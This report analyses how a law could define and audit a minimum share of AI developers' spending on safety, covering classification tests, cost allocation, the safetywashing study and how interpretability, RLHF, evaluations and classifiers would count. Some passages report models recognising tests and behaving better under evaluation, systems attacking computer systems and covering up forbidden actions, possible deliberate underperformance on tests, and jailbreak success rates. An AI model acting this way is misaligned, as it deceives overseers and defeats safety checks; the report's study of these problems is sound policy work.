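# Classifying, allocating and auditing AI safety spending under a legal ratio mandate

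## What a safety spending ratio is and what it needs to work

A safety spending ratio is the share of an AI developer's spending that goes on making its systems safe. A law could require that share to stay above a fixed minimum, much as US health insurers must already meet a spending rule called the medical loss ratio. The definition fits on one line:

safety ratio = spending that counts as safety ÷ total spending the law refers to

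A developer complies if the numerator divided by the denominator is at least the legal minimum, called the floor.

A ratio has some appeal as a legal instrument because the required spending grows with the company, whereas a fixed dollar amount would soon become trivial for a business whose budget keeps multiplying. It also leaves the choice of research to people who know the research. But the ratio measures only effort, so a developer that spends a third of its budget on safety work that finds nothing useful can have a higher ratio than one that makes its models much safer with an inexpensive idea.

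A company can also raise its reported ratio without doing any more safety work. Suppose it spends 100 in total, 6 of it on safety, and the floor is 10 percent. It can comply by moving 4 from other work into safety, by adding about 4.4 in new safety spending (more than 4 because the new money also raises the total), or by relabeling 4 of its other spending as safety. Moving the money and relabeling it produce exactly the same ratio, so a regulator who sees only the ratio cannot tell which the company did.

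### What the money buys

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a leading AI company's computing power among three uses: serving customers, building stronger models, and making those models less likely to cause harm. All three compete for the same chips. Each use is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours.

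Training is the process that produces a model. Computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or perform a task. Developers run inference to serve customers, but they also run a lot of it for their own research and testing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a further stage of training. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers that would score well. Developers use RLHF to teach a model to refuse requests for help with a poison. They also use it, often in the same training run, to make the model clear, polite and useful, which is what customers pay for. RLHF is the standard example of mixed-purpose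 work, which makes a model safer and also more capable or more saleable.

Interpretability is the study of which patterns inside a model correspond to which ideas and how those patterns combine to produce an answer. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and in safety work especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Safeguard classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block those on forbidden subjects. Because the classifiers run alongside the product, their cost is largely inference and rises with sales.

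### The call for one third

The idea of a minimum share comes from scientists. In October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain, Insurance Journal reported on a paper that called on companies and governments to put at least one third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use. Its signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the final version of the paper, appeared in *Science* in May 2024 and makes the same request of "major tech companies and public funders".

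They based their case on the gap between investment in training the most advanced models, which was tripling every year, and safety research, which by the estimates they cited made up only 1 to 3 percent of publications on AI. They argued that larger models and more computing power would not solve the safety problems by themselves, so the problems needed dedicated research. They acknowledged that this research might not succeed in time, but thought more effort had a fair chance of paying off because so few people had tried.

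A second group, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, worded the demand more like a rule. In their statement from Oxford, IDAIS (2023), its Chinese and Western scientists asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, contains the same text.

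Bengio and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at one third. They say only that the sum would be comparable to what companies spend on AI capabilities. Taken literally, this is puzzling, since a third for safety and about a third for capabilities leaves another third for something they do not name. The figure is probably best read as a statement of priority, and it is certainly not an estimate of what the research would cost.

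The list of work that the third would fund is also long. It includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to stop models from deceiving the people who oversee them. But it also includes robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which any paying customer wants too, as well as methods for reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations, and defences against attacks by people who misuse AI. A company could spend a good part of its third on projects that a narrower definition of safety would exclude.

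The one third was a request. The same paper has a separate part on what governments should impose by law, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, access for outside auditors and legal liability, but the spending share is not in that part. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured was also voluntary. A statutory floor therefore goes further than the scientists' request, although others have since proposed mandatory minimums. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have the government set minimum shares of computing power, for example 25 percent for safety research done in the open.

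### The legal position in December 2026

No known law or bill sets a safety spending ratio for AI developers, though American states have introduced hundreds of AI bills, so an obscure exception is possible. The laws that have passed on frontier AI (the most powerful general-purpose models) regulate procedures and disclosure, not budgets.

Three states have such laws: California (S.B. 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (S.B. 315). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, finds that the laws share a common core. A developer must write and publish a safety framework, redacted if necessary, that describes the severe risks of its models and its precautions against them. It must assess each model's risks and take measures to reduce them. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, in California and Illinois typically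 within 15 days and in New York within 72 hours, with a 24-hour limit where there is an imminent threat to life.

Illinois requires developers to use a third-party evaluator. CSIS found that California and New York dropped the same requirement from earlier drafts and now require developers only to disclose whether they used one. These state laws apply to few companies. According to the legal news service JD Supra, California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

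None of this settles whether the precautions are good enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state laws require frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. Its companion, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, goes further and says that no current law or proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. ARI proposes federal minimum standards enforced by government examiners. This proposal competes with the spending ratio as much as it complements it, because an examiner who can judge the precautions themselves has less need to know what they cost.

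The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most useful bill in Congress for someone drafting a ratio. It defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", but uses the definition only to sort companies by size. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on these activities over 36 months and taken more than $50 million in revenue, while the thresholds for a "very large" developer are $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) puts about five companies in the top tier and says the spending test is meant to cover developers with modest revenue and enormous budgets, which an earlier draft had missed. Very large developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to assess whether their precautions are adequate,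 so ARI's verdict on the proposals seems a little too sweeping.

The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on their own draft that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. The White House accord that AI companies signed the same month is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure, again without reference to budgets.

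### Four decisions

A legislature that wanted to set a minimum safety spending ratio would therefore have little precedent to follow. It would have to decide what counts as safety spending, what total to measure it against, how to divide costs shared between safety and other work, and who checks the result.

The FRONTIER Act shows how much work the first decision involves. Its definition of spending combines security and evaluation with training, and nobody has to separate them because the bill uses only the total. A ratio requires separate amounts. Security is hard to classify because a team that prevents theft of a model's weights protects both the public from people who might misuse them and the company's most valuable trade secret. The company would have paid for much of that team without any law.

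Drafters have already defined the total in different ways. Under the House bill, an amount counts whether the company treats it as a running expense or as an investment to write off over several years. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball counts expenditures that US accounting rules recognise and that are "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and development, leaving out some general corporate overhead. The scientists' one third referred to research and development budgets, which would normally exclude the cost of serving customers. Gan's opening scenario shows how much this matters. A hypothetical company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Safety's share is 5 percent of all computing power, but 5 out of 55, or about 9 percent, of the computing power used for research.

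Of the four decisions, how to divide shared costs may be the easiest to exploit. Data centres, electricity, chips that stand idle between jobs, lawyers and recruiters all serve the whole company. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If computing power is pooled this way, no invoice shows what the safety team's share cost. Somebody has to choose a measure for dividing the bill, such as hours of chip use or number of staff. A safety team with many people and few chips will be assigned a larger share if the bill is divided by staff than if it is divided by chip use.

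A spending ratio also needs auditing, and existing audit provisions cannot be applied to it unchanged. The House bill would require large developers to hire an independent third party every year, with no financial interest on either side, but that auditor would check whether the company has kept to its own safety framework. Checking whether 300 million dollars of chip time really went on interpretability requires someone who can read the company's accounts and computing records and who understands enough of the research to recognise what a given job was for.

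The percentage will probably get most of the political attention, but it may matter less than any of these choices. A 20 percent floor that counts RLHF as safety spending can be easier to meet than a 10 percent floor that excludes it.

### The example developer

To make such comparisons concrete, this report uses an invented company, called the example developer. It spends 10,000 million dollars a year and faces a safety spending floor of 10 percent. All its figures are invented and do not estimate any real company's budget.

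| Spending in one year (million dollars) | Compute | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed safety work | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Interpretability and evaluations | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| RLHF | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Capability work | 5,500 | 1,500 | 7,000 |
| Shared overhead | not divided | not divided | 1,000 |
| **All spending** | | | **10,000** |

"Undisputed" means that the company, the regulator and the company's critics would all accept the work as safety. Interpretability and evaluations have their own line because people who agree about their value can still disagree about their purpose. Understanding a model better may help its developer control it, but may also help build a stronger one. RLHF is the largest contested line, and most of its cost is computing. Capability work is everything the company does to make its models more powerful. Shared overhead is the 1,000 million that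 the company does not assign to any of the other four lines in its books.

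## Tests for deciding whether work counts as safety

Leaving aside any share of overhead, the example developer's ratio is 20 percent if RLHF, interpretability and evaluations all count as safety and 5 percent if none do. Whether the developer meets its floor therefore depends on how the law defines safety work, and a drafter can choose among at least five kinds of definition.

| Test | Work counts as safety if | What an inspector would look at |
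|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the company began it mainly to make models safer | proposals and approvals from before the work started |
| Effect | it does not also make models more capable, or does so by less than a set amount | test scores with and without the work |
| Organisation | a designated safety team did it | staff lists and departmental budgets |
| Statutory list | the law names the activity and does not exclude it | a description of the work |
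| But-for | the company would not have done it for commercial reasons alone | customer demand and earlier spending |

Suppose the company's safety team spends 40 million dollars training a model to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. The team began the project because confident mistakes about drug doses could hurt people. Hospitals had been asking for the feature for a year. The finished model also gets better at mathematics, since it goes back over the steps it has flagged. The purpose and organisation tests would count all 40 million dollars as safety spending, while the but-for test or a strict effect test would count none of it. The result under a statutory list depends on whether the drafters thought of this kind of work.

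### Teams and lists

The organisation test is the easiest to apply. An inspector needs only a staff list and a budget by department, which the company keeps anyway, and doesn't have to judge the research. But the company draws its own organisation chart, so it can raise its ratio by moving the people who run RLHF into a division called Safety without changing their work. The test also undercounts safety spending when a company puts safety researchers in product teams, because their cost drops out of the numerator even though they may well do more good there.

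A legislature could tighten the rule, for example by counting a team only if its staff have no product duties and its head has no product targets. That would stop the crudest reorganisations, but an inspector would then have to find out what work the team does, which the organisation test was supposed to avoid. Team membership is probably more useful as evidence under one of the other tests than as a definition.

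Lawyers would probably propose a statutory list first. A company can look up its planned work before spending anything, and two inspectors using the same list should usually agree.

A list of methods that count as safety work goes out of date quickly. Researchers who worried about safety helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so a list drafted in 2020 might well have included it. Within a few years, companies were using it to make chatbots that customers would pay for. A list also steers money towards methods that were familiar when it was written, because a new method earns no credit until the list changes. The usual remedy is to let an agency revise the list every year.

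A more basic difficulty with a list is that whoever writes it needs a reason to include one activity and leave out another, and that reason will be about purpose, effect or what companies do anyway. A list therefore records the results of some other test. It is still useful, because the argument over what to include takes place once, in public, and before anybody knows which company's compliance depends on it.

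### Purpose, as statisticians use it

Governments have long classified research by purpose, using rules from the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to research statistics, first issued in 1963 and last revised in 2015. To count as research and development under the manual, an activity must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that others could use or reproduce.

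These criteria distinguish research from routine work, but not safety research from other research. They would still matter if a legislature set its floor as a share of research and development, as the scientists did with their one third. Inventing a new way to screen customers' requests would meet all five criteria, but running the finished screen on a billion requests would not, even if it prevented many accidents.

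Statisticians sort government research budgets by objective, such as defence, health or energy. They go by what the funder wanted, and where a programme has several aims, they put all of its funding under the main one. The manual's 2002 edition gives the example of a government that pays for an aircraft mainly for military reasons but also hopes for exports and a boost to civil aviation. Statisticians would count the whole sum as defence.

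That edition also offers two principles for hard cases, and both carry over well to AI. First, a project that exists only because another programme needed it belongs with that programme, so a data tool built solely for a safety experiment would be safety spending. Second, if people later rework a result for a different use, the reworking belongs to the new use and the original research keeps its classification. If engineers used a safety team's discovery a year later to speed up training, their work would be capability spending, but the safety team's research would still be safety spending.

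A purpose test lets a company plan to meet a floor, because the company knows its purposes when it sets its budget. It does not fall below the floor because an experiment had a lucky side effect. However, the people who know the purpose of the work also gain from describing it as safety. Statisticians can mostly accept this because little depends on the answer to a survey. Government funders also usually write down the aim before giving money to somebody else, whereas the funder and the researcher inside a company may work together. A law can require documents written before the results are known. This makes it harder to invent a purpose afterwards, but does little to stop a manager from writing the proposal to meet the floor.

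If safety must be the only purpose of the work, almost nothing a business does will qualify, but if it need only be one of several purposes, almost everything could. The statisticians' rule, "main purpose", seems the only workable version, and it resembles "predominantly attributable" in Ball's draft statute. It does create a sharp cutoff, since a project that is 51 percent about safety counts at its full cost and one that is 49 percent about safety doesn't count at all.

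### What the company would have done anyway

Of the five tests, the but-for test best fits the purpose of the floor. If customers already pay for a piece of work, the public gains nothing from a law that gives credit for it. Carbon-offset schemes use the same reasoning, called additionality. A forest earns credits only if someone would otherwise have cut it down.

This test is easily confused with one that counts work only if the company would not have done it *without the law*. Safety research that a developer funds out of conviction passes the but-for test in the table, because no commercial motive explains it. Under the other test it would not count, because the developer would have funded it anyway. The commercial version is preferable because the other could give the most conscientious company in the industry the lowest ratio.

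Nobody can observe what a company would have done anyway. Nearly every precaution has some commercial value, if only because a company whose model helps to poison people will lose customers and lose lawsuits. If buyers began to insist on safe models, more safety work would become commercially worthwhile and stop counting under the test, so reported ratios would fall even though the models had become safer.

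A regulator could instead rely on signs that are easier to check. It might exclude work that the company sells as a separate product or advertises as a feature, or count only spending above an earlier year's level. An earlier-year baseline rewards companies that did little before the law, so the exclusions look more promising. In practice, lawmakers would then use the but-for test mainly to decide what a statutory list should exclude.

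### Effects on capability

An effect test classifies work by its results, whatever anyone intended. This is attractive because the public has an interest in whether a model became more dangerous or more capable, and a company cannot change that by describing its intentions differently. But the test requires someone to determine the effect. AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could draw the line between safety and capabilities research, partly because the company knows far more about its research than the regulator does and partly because most research probably mixes the two. The effect may also appear long after the company has filed its report for the year.

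A test's strictness depends on how it treats mixed-purpose work. For example, a safety project might cost $100 million and have a modest capability spillover. A strict rule would count none of that spending as safety, a threshold rule would count all of it if the spillover were small enough, and a discount rule would subtract an amount proportional to the spillover.

AI Futures Project assumed in a simulation that devoting 25 percent of a company's computing power to safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent spent on them directly. That is a spillover of one fifth, though it is assumed rather than measured. At that rate, a discount rule would credit the project with 80 million, and the example developer would have to spend 1,250 million on such projects to meet its floor of 1,000 million.

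The group prefers to make companies publish their safety research, which removes much of the need to judge it. Alternatively, it suggests that auditors check that the computing power goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its best models. The government would then adjust the floor according to the size of these spillovers, in a direction that depends on its goal. If it wants a fixed amount of real safety work, it should raise the floor when spillovers are large, to offset the loss. If it wants to slow AI down, it should lower the floor, because the required research is itself speeding up AI development.

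### Two definitions written for a slowdown

In November 2026, two pairs of writers published definitions on the same day. Both pairs were working on "pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI progress, in this case by limiting the computing power that companies use to improve their models. They therefore defined capability work, and safety work is only part of what is left over. The two definitions are not wholly independent, since Thomas Larsen co-wrote one and commented on drafts of the other.

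*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) adopts the strict effect test. Compute counts as capabilities if it improves them at all, even if the same work also improves safety. The paper's central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Compute used for customer traffic normally counts as serving customers, but the part used for traffic that the company later trains on counts as capabilities.

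Read literally, "any positive effect" would disqualify much safety research. The descriptions of individual categories are looser. Non-capabilities research may have "minimal" capability spillovers, and running a model internally counts as safety work if it has no "significant" ones. An engineer preparing an internal estimate could work with three different thresholds, but a company facing a fine would argue for the loosest and its regulator for the strictest. Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little so long as a company cannot use its supposedly harmless compute to make large capability gains. In the version they posted on a blog a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

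Their classification also has a useful default, which is to count any research and development as capability work unless it qualifies as non-capabilities work. Doubtful cases therefore go against the company unless someone shows that the spillover is small.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, classify kinds of activity rather than trace the effect of each job. They begin with what the definition must achieve. A large cut in the compute spent on "capabilities activities" must slow AI progress substantially, even when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the label. The definition must also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. This last requirement is clever because people can settle whether an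 activity fits a description, but often can't settle its effect on capabilities.

As they point out, a very simple definition that treats everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would satisfy all of this. They prefer to exempt some work so that companies can put the remaining compute into safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", and the second reason implies that serving outside customers is exempt too. They presumably specify "narrow" because exempting safety work broad enough to improve a model in general would defeat the purpose.

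Westover and Sheffield use two rules of thumb to set the boundaries. They would much rather label harmless work as capabilities work than fail to label work that speeds up AI, and they don't think it matters much how activities that use little computing power are classified. If the exemptions prove hard to police, they would consider dropping the one for narrow safety activities, the one for narrow product development, or both, which would move the definition back towards the simple one. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to measure accurately which work improves capabilities, and they do not claim that theirs does.

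The two proposals would often classify work the same way, but they require the difficult judgement at different stages. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, someone has to estimate the effect of each job, using a mixture of AI and human classification. Westover and Sheffield's version uses categories of activity, so most of the judging happens when the drafters write the descriptions. That makes it easier to turn into law, but also gives companies a fixed text to work around.

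Neither definition can be used unchanged in a safety ratio, because work that falls outside capabilities isn't necessarily safety work. Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with a made-up company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 4 percent for other research, while 7 percent stands idle. The remaining 2 percent handles customer traffic that the company later trains on, so it counts as capability work. That leaves 34 percent of the compute outside capabilities, but at most 8 percent, the classifiers and the other research, could be called safety. A law that credited everything outside capabilities would let the company meet a 30 percent floor mostly by serving customers.

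A safety floor needs a positive definition of safety and at least three categories of work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of AI research and development, safety research and development, and use by outside customers. Companies are starting to do this sort of accounting themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute and describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures.

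A government that wants to limit capability work can fall back on the simplest definition, which counts no work as safety, and still have a working if blunt limit. Under a minimum for safety spending, the same definition would set every company's numerator to zero and make compliance impossible. Dropping the exemption for narrow safety work would have much the same result. A safety minimum therefore needs a better definition of safety than a cap on capabilities does.

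The preference for false positives has a drawback under both kinds of law. Suppose an inspector might well classify a promising safety project as capabilities. Under a cap, the project has to compete with real capability work for limited compute, and will probably lose. Under a floor, it earns no credit, so managers will favour a duller project that is sure to qualify. A cautious definition keeps out relabelled capability work, but it also pushes safety research towards the projects that are easiest to recognise as safety, which may not be the most useful ones.

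Ignoring work that uses little compute barely changes the total if the law counts GPU-hours, but it can matter a lot if the law counts dollars. Staff account for $200 million of the example developer's $500 million in undisputed safety spending, and some of them may use almost no compute.

### The safetywashing study

All of these definitions rely on somebody's judgement about what helps capabilities. In 2024 a group led from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tried to replace part of that judgement with a statistic. Safety benchmarks are standard tests meant to measure whether a model is, for instance, honest or hard to misuse. The group suspected that many of these scores rise whenever a model gets more capable, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in capabilities as safety progress, the practice that gives *Safetywashing*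 (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) its title.

They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale, so that each test had an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most:

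capabilities score = w₁ × score on test 1 + w₂ × score on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12

The analysis produces the weights w, so nobody has to choose them. This single score captured about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models and 78 percent among 27 base models, which had not yet been trained further to work as chatbots. Models that do well on one test therefore tend to do well on the others. Among the chat models the paper lists, scores run from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

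Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and used Spearman correlation to compare that ranking with the capability ranking. The correlation is 100 percent when the two rankings match exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when more capable models tend to do worse on safety. As a cross-check, they repeated the comparison with the amount of computing used to train each model, which they could establish or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

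To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests meant to measure the same thing. Scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 82 percent, and the capability tests in the study correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40 percent low.

Researchers had commonly used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which another model grades the answers to match human preferences. Its scores had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capability and 79.8 percent with training compute. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the correlations were 62.1 and 61.5 percent. This evidence suggests that both worked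 much like tests of general ability. Some of the best base models also beat many chat models on MT-Bench.

Ren and colleagues also collected arguments about whether alignment is separate from capability. One side holds that they are separate because capability is what a model can do and alignment is how well people can direct it. The other replies that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to please them makes it cleverer. Ren and colleagues think such arguments are a poor guide in either direction, and they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. This is a problem for people drafting a statutory list, who have little besides such arguments to go on.

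The percentages come from models released by mid-2024. Today's systems are far more capable and do much of their work as agents, so the correlations could have risen or fallen, and a regulator would have to measure them again. Ready-made composite scores now exist for the capability side of the comparison. AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests to make it harder for companies to game. The definitions of November 2026 classify activities or computing jobs instead of using correlations.

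### Could a correlation be a legal test?

A law that counted spending as safety only if it went towards a benchmark with a capability correlation below 40 percent would define safety badly, even though a company, a regulator and a court could all recompute the number. The main problem is that the correlation measures the wrong direction of influence. The study shows that safety scores can rise because models become more capable, whereas an effect test must establish whether a particular piece of safety work makes models more capable. A team might raise its score on a highly correlated benchmark with a method that adds nothing to capability, or discover something very valuable for training while working on an uncorrelated benchmark.

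The statistic is also imprecise. If the 26 models are treated as a random sample, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly zero to almost 70 percent. Even Chatbot Arena's 62.1 percent is not above the threshold with much confidence. Many of the models are closely related, which reduces the precision further. A company could also dispute the choice of models every year.

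The test can also be gamed. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a near-zero correlation with capabilities and would easily pass. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is any good. A subject can still be important when the correlation is high, because capable models cause fewer accidents of some kinds.

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capabilities could at least serve as a warning sign. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report this correlation. A law could require the same of any developer that relies on a benchmark to show that its spending was for safety. If the correlation were high, the developer would have to show that its safety work, rather than just a larger model, had raised the score. The natural way to do this is to compare the same model with and without the new technique on tests of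 safety and general ability. For an expensive project, the developer may well have run that comparison already, since its engineers would want to know the result.

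## How interpretability, RLHF, evaluations and safeguards come out under each test

Comparing a model with and without a technique works well when the technique changes the model. But interpretability researchers mostly study a model without changing it, evaluators test it, classifiers run alongside it, and security staff protect it from theft. An inspector has to classify this work by what the developer uses it for, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that developers use nearly all of it for more than one purpose.

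### Interpretability

A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations, which interpretability researchers try to turn into something people can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study to do this. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, so the description has to contain much of the original's information. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, but the team found that they became more informative as it went on.

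Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The auditors found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it had recognised a test, although it never said so. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use. Anthropic had met this problem before, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then altered the model's activations to suppress its awareness of the tests, which helped the auditors see how it would behave without that awareness.

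*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Newer models also do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

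The same tools can improve the product. *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026), an online article, reports that Anthropic also used the translation method to diagnose a fault in Claude's language output and shipped the fix in Opus 4.6. This account is second-hand, but engineers who can find out why a model misled an auditor can probably also find out why it gave a customer a bad answer.

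A strict effect test would probably exclude interpretability, because fixing a model's faults also makes it slightly better. A threshold test would probably allow it, given the effects known so far. However, *Defining alignment research* argues that research is very hard to classify by its impacts, because great research often connects fields in ways that become apparent only as the work proceeds. Early physicists, for example, studied the motions of the stars and found laws that also govern objects on Earth. If interpretability one day explains how models learn, engineers could use the explanation to make them learn faster, years after an inspector approved the spending as safety.

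Interpretability does better under the other tests. Its main purpose at Anthropic is now clearly safety, and Lindsey's post is close to the evidence a purpose test needs because it publicly states the aims of the work. The company would still have to exclude hours spent fixing product faults. The scientists who asked for one third put interpretability on their list, so a statutory list would almost certainly include it. Interpretability also mostly passes the but-for test, since a company can sell a chatbot without knowing what its activations mean, but that argument gets weaker each time engineers use the tools to fix something customers have complained about.

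### RLHF and the rest of post-training

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. All later training is called post-training, which includes RLHF. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. At Anthropic, then, the same stage serves both capability and safety. Only part of it is RLHF, because a computer can check whether a model's code works, and developers can train on the result without human ratings. A law that gave credit for "post-training" in general could therefore let a company report its coding training as safety.

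RLHF itself made models more useful from the start. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many.

Post-training also has a real but limited safety benefit, because it teaches a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86 percent of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving an answer it would normally refuse) succeeded against a model protected only by its built-in safety training. Such training is much better at stopping casual misuse than at stopping a determined attacker.

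RLHF as a whole fails the but-for test, although a company could argue with some justification that all of it is safety work because a model that ignores or misunderstands instructions is dangerous. A model fresh from pretraining merely continues whatever text it receives. Nobody would pay much for one, so every developer would do most of this training without a law. RLHF as a whole also fails a strict effect test, and it would be hard to find a chatbot company whose *main* purpose in doing it was safety.

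The organisation test gives the opposite answer. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's alignment team develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and also works on the product's ideal persona. If the law counted everything a safety team does, Anthropic could report the cost of designing its assistant's personality as safety spending.

A statutory list could separate the parts of RLHF that are clearly about safety, such as writing examples of dangerous requests and paying experts to judge the refusals. These are invoiced separately. The computing cost is harder to separate because the refusal examples usually go into the same training run as everything else, so someone has to divide the cost of the run.

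### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

To test whether a model can do something dangerous, evaluators give it a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and grade the result. *Frontier Red Team*, the web page of the group that does much of this work at Anthropic, describes the group's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and building prototype defences. The page also features projects on proving software correct and on finding weaknesses in open-source code. Both are useful to the public, but neither is an evaluation of a dangerous capability, so an organisation test would count other work along with the evaluations.

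Evaluations can help capability research because developers also need automatically graded tasks for reinforcement learning. An engineer who has built a hundred hacking challenges to measure a model can train the next model on them. Dean and Larsen's illustrative compute log lists an evaluation script and a set of training environments as the data for a single research job, and the file names don't show whether the job tested a model or improved one.

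A thorough evaluation may require some capability training. AI Futures Project worries that companies could make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research ability, and suggests training the models further on such tasks to reveal what they can do. The tester then temporarily has a model that is better at AI research. Little harm is done if the tester deletes it afterwards, but an inspector would want to confirm the deletion.

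Some measurements are useful for both safety policy and ordinary engineering. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies set common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. Developers would track loss without any safety policy, so the cost of measuring it should earn no credit under a but-for test, even if a future safety rule uses it.

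Evaluations of whether a model can help with biological weapons are much easier to classify. They pass the purpose and but-for tests, and a drafter can easily describe them in a list. They also pass a strict effect test if the tasks are kept out of training. There is little public evidence that these evaluations have made models more capable, and the main worry is how a company might use the tasks later. However, state laws already require large developers to assess severe risks, so a spending floor would partly give credit for work that another law requires. The commercial version of the but-for test doesn't prevent this, because a legal duty is not a commercial reason.

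### Classifiers that screen for misuse

Anthropic's first classifiers for blocking help with chemical, biological and similar weapons cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased computation by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. The company's newer system starts with a probe that takes little computation because it uses activations the model already produces while answering. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier checks both sides of the conversation.

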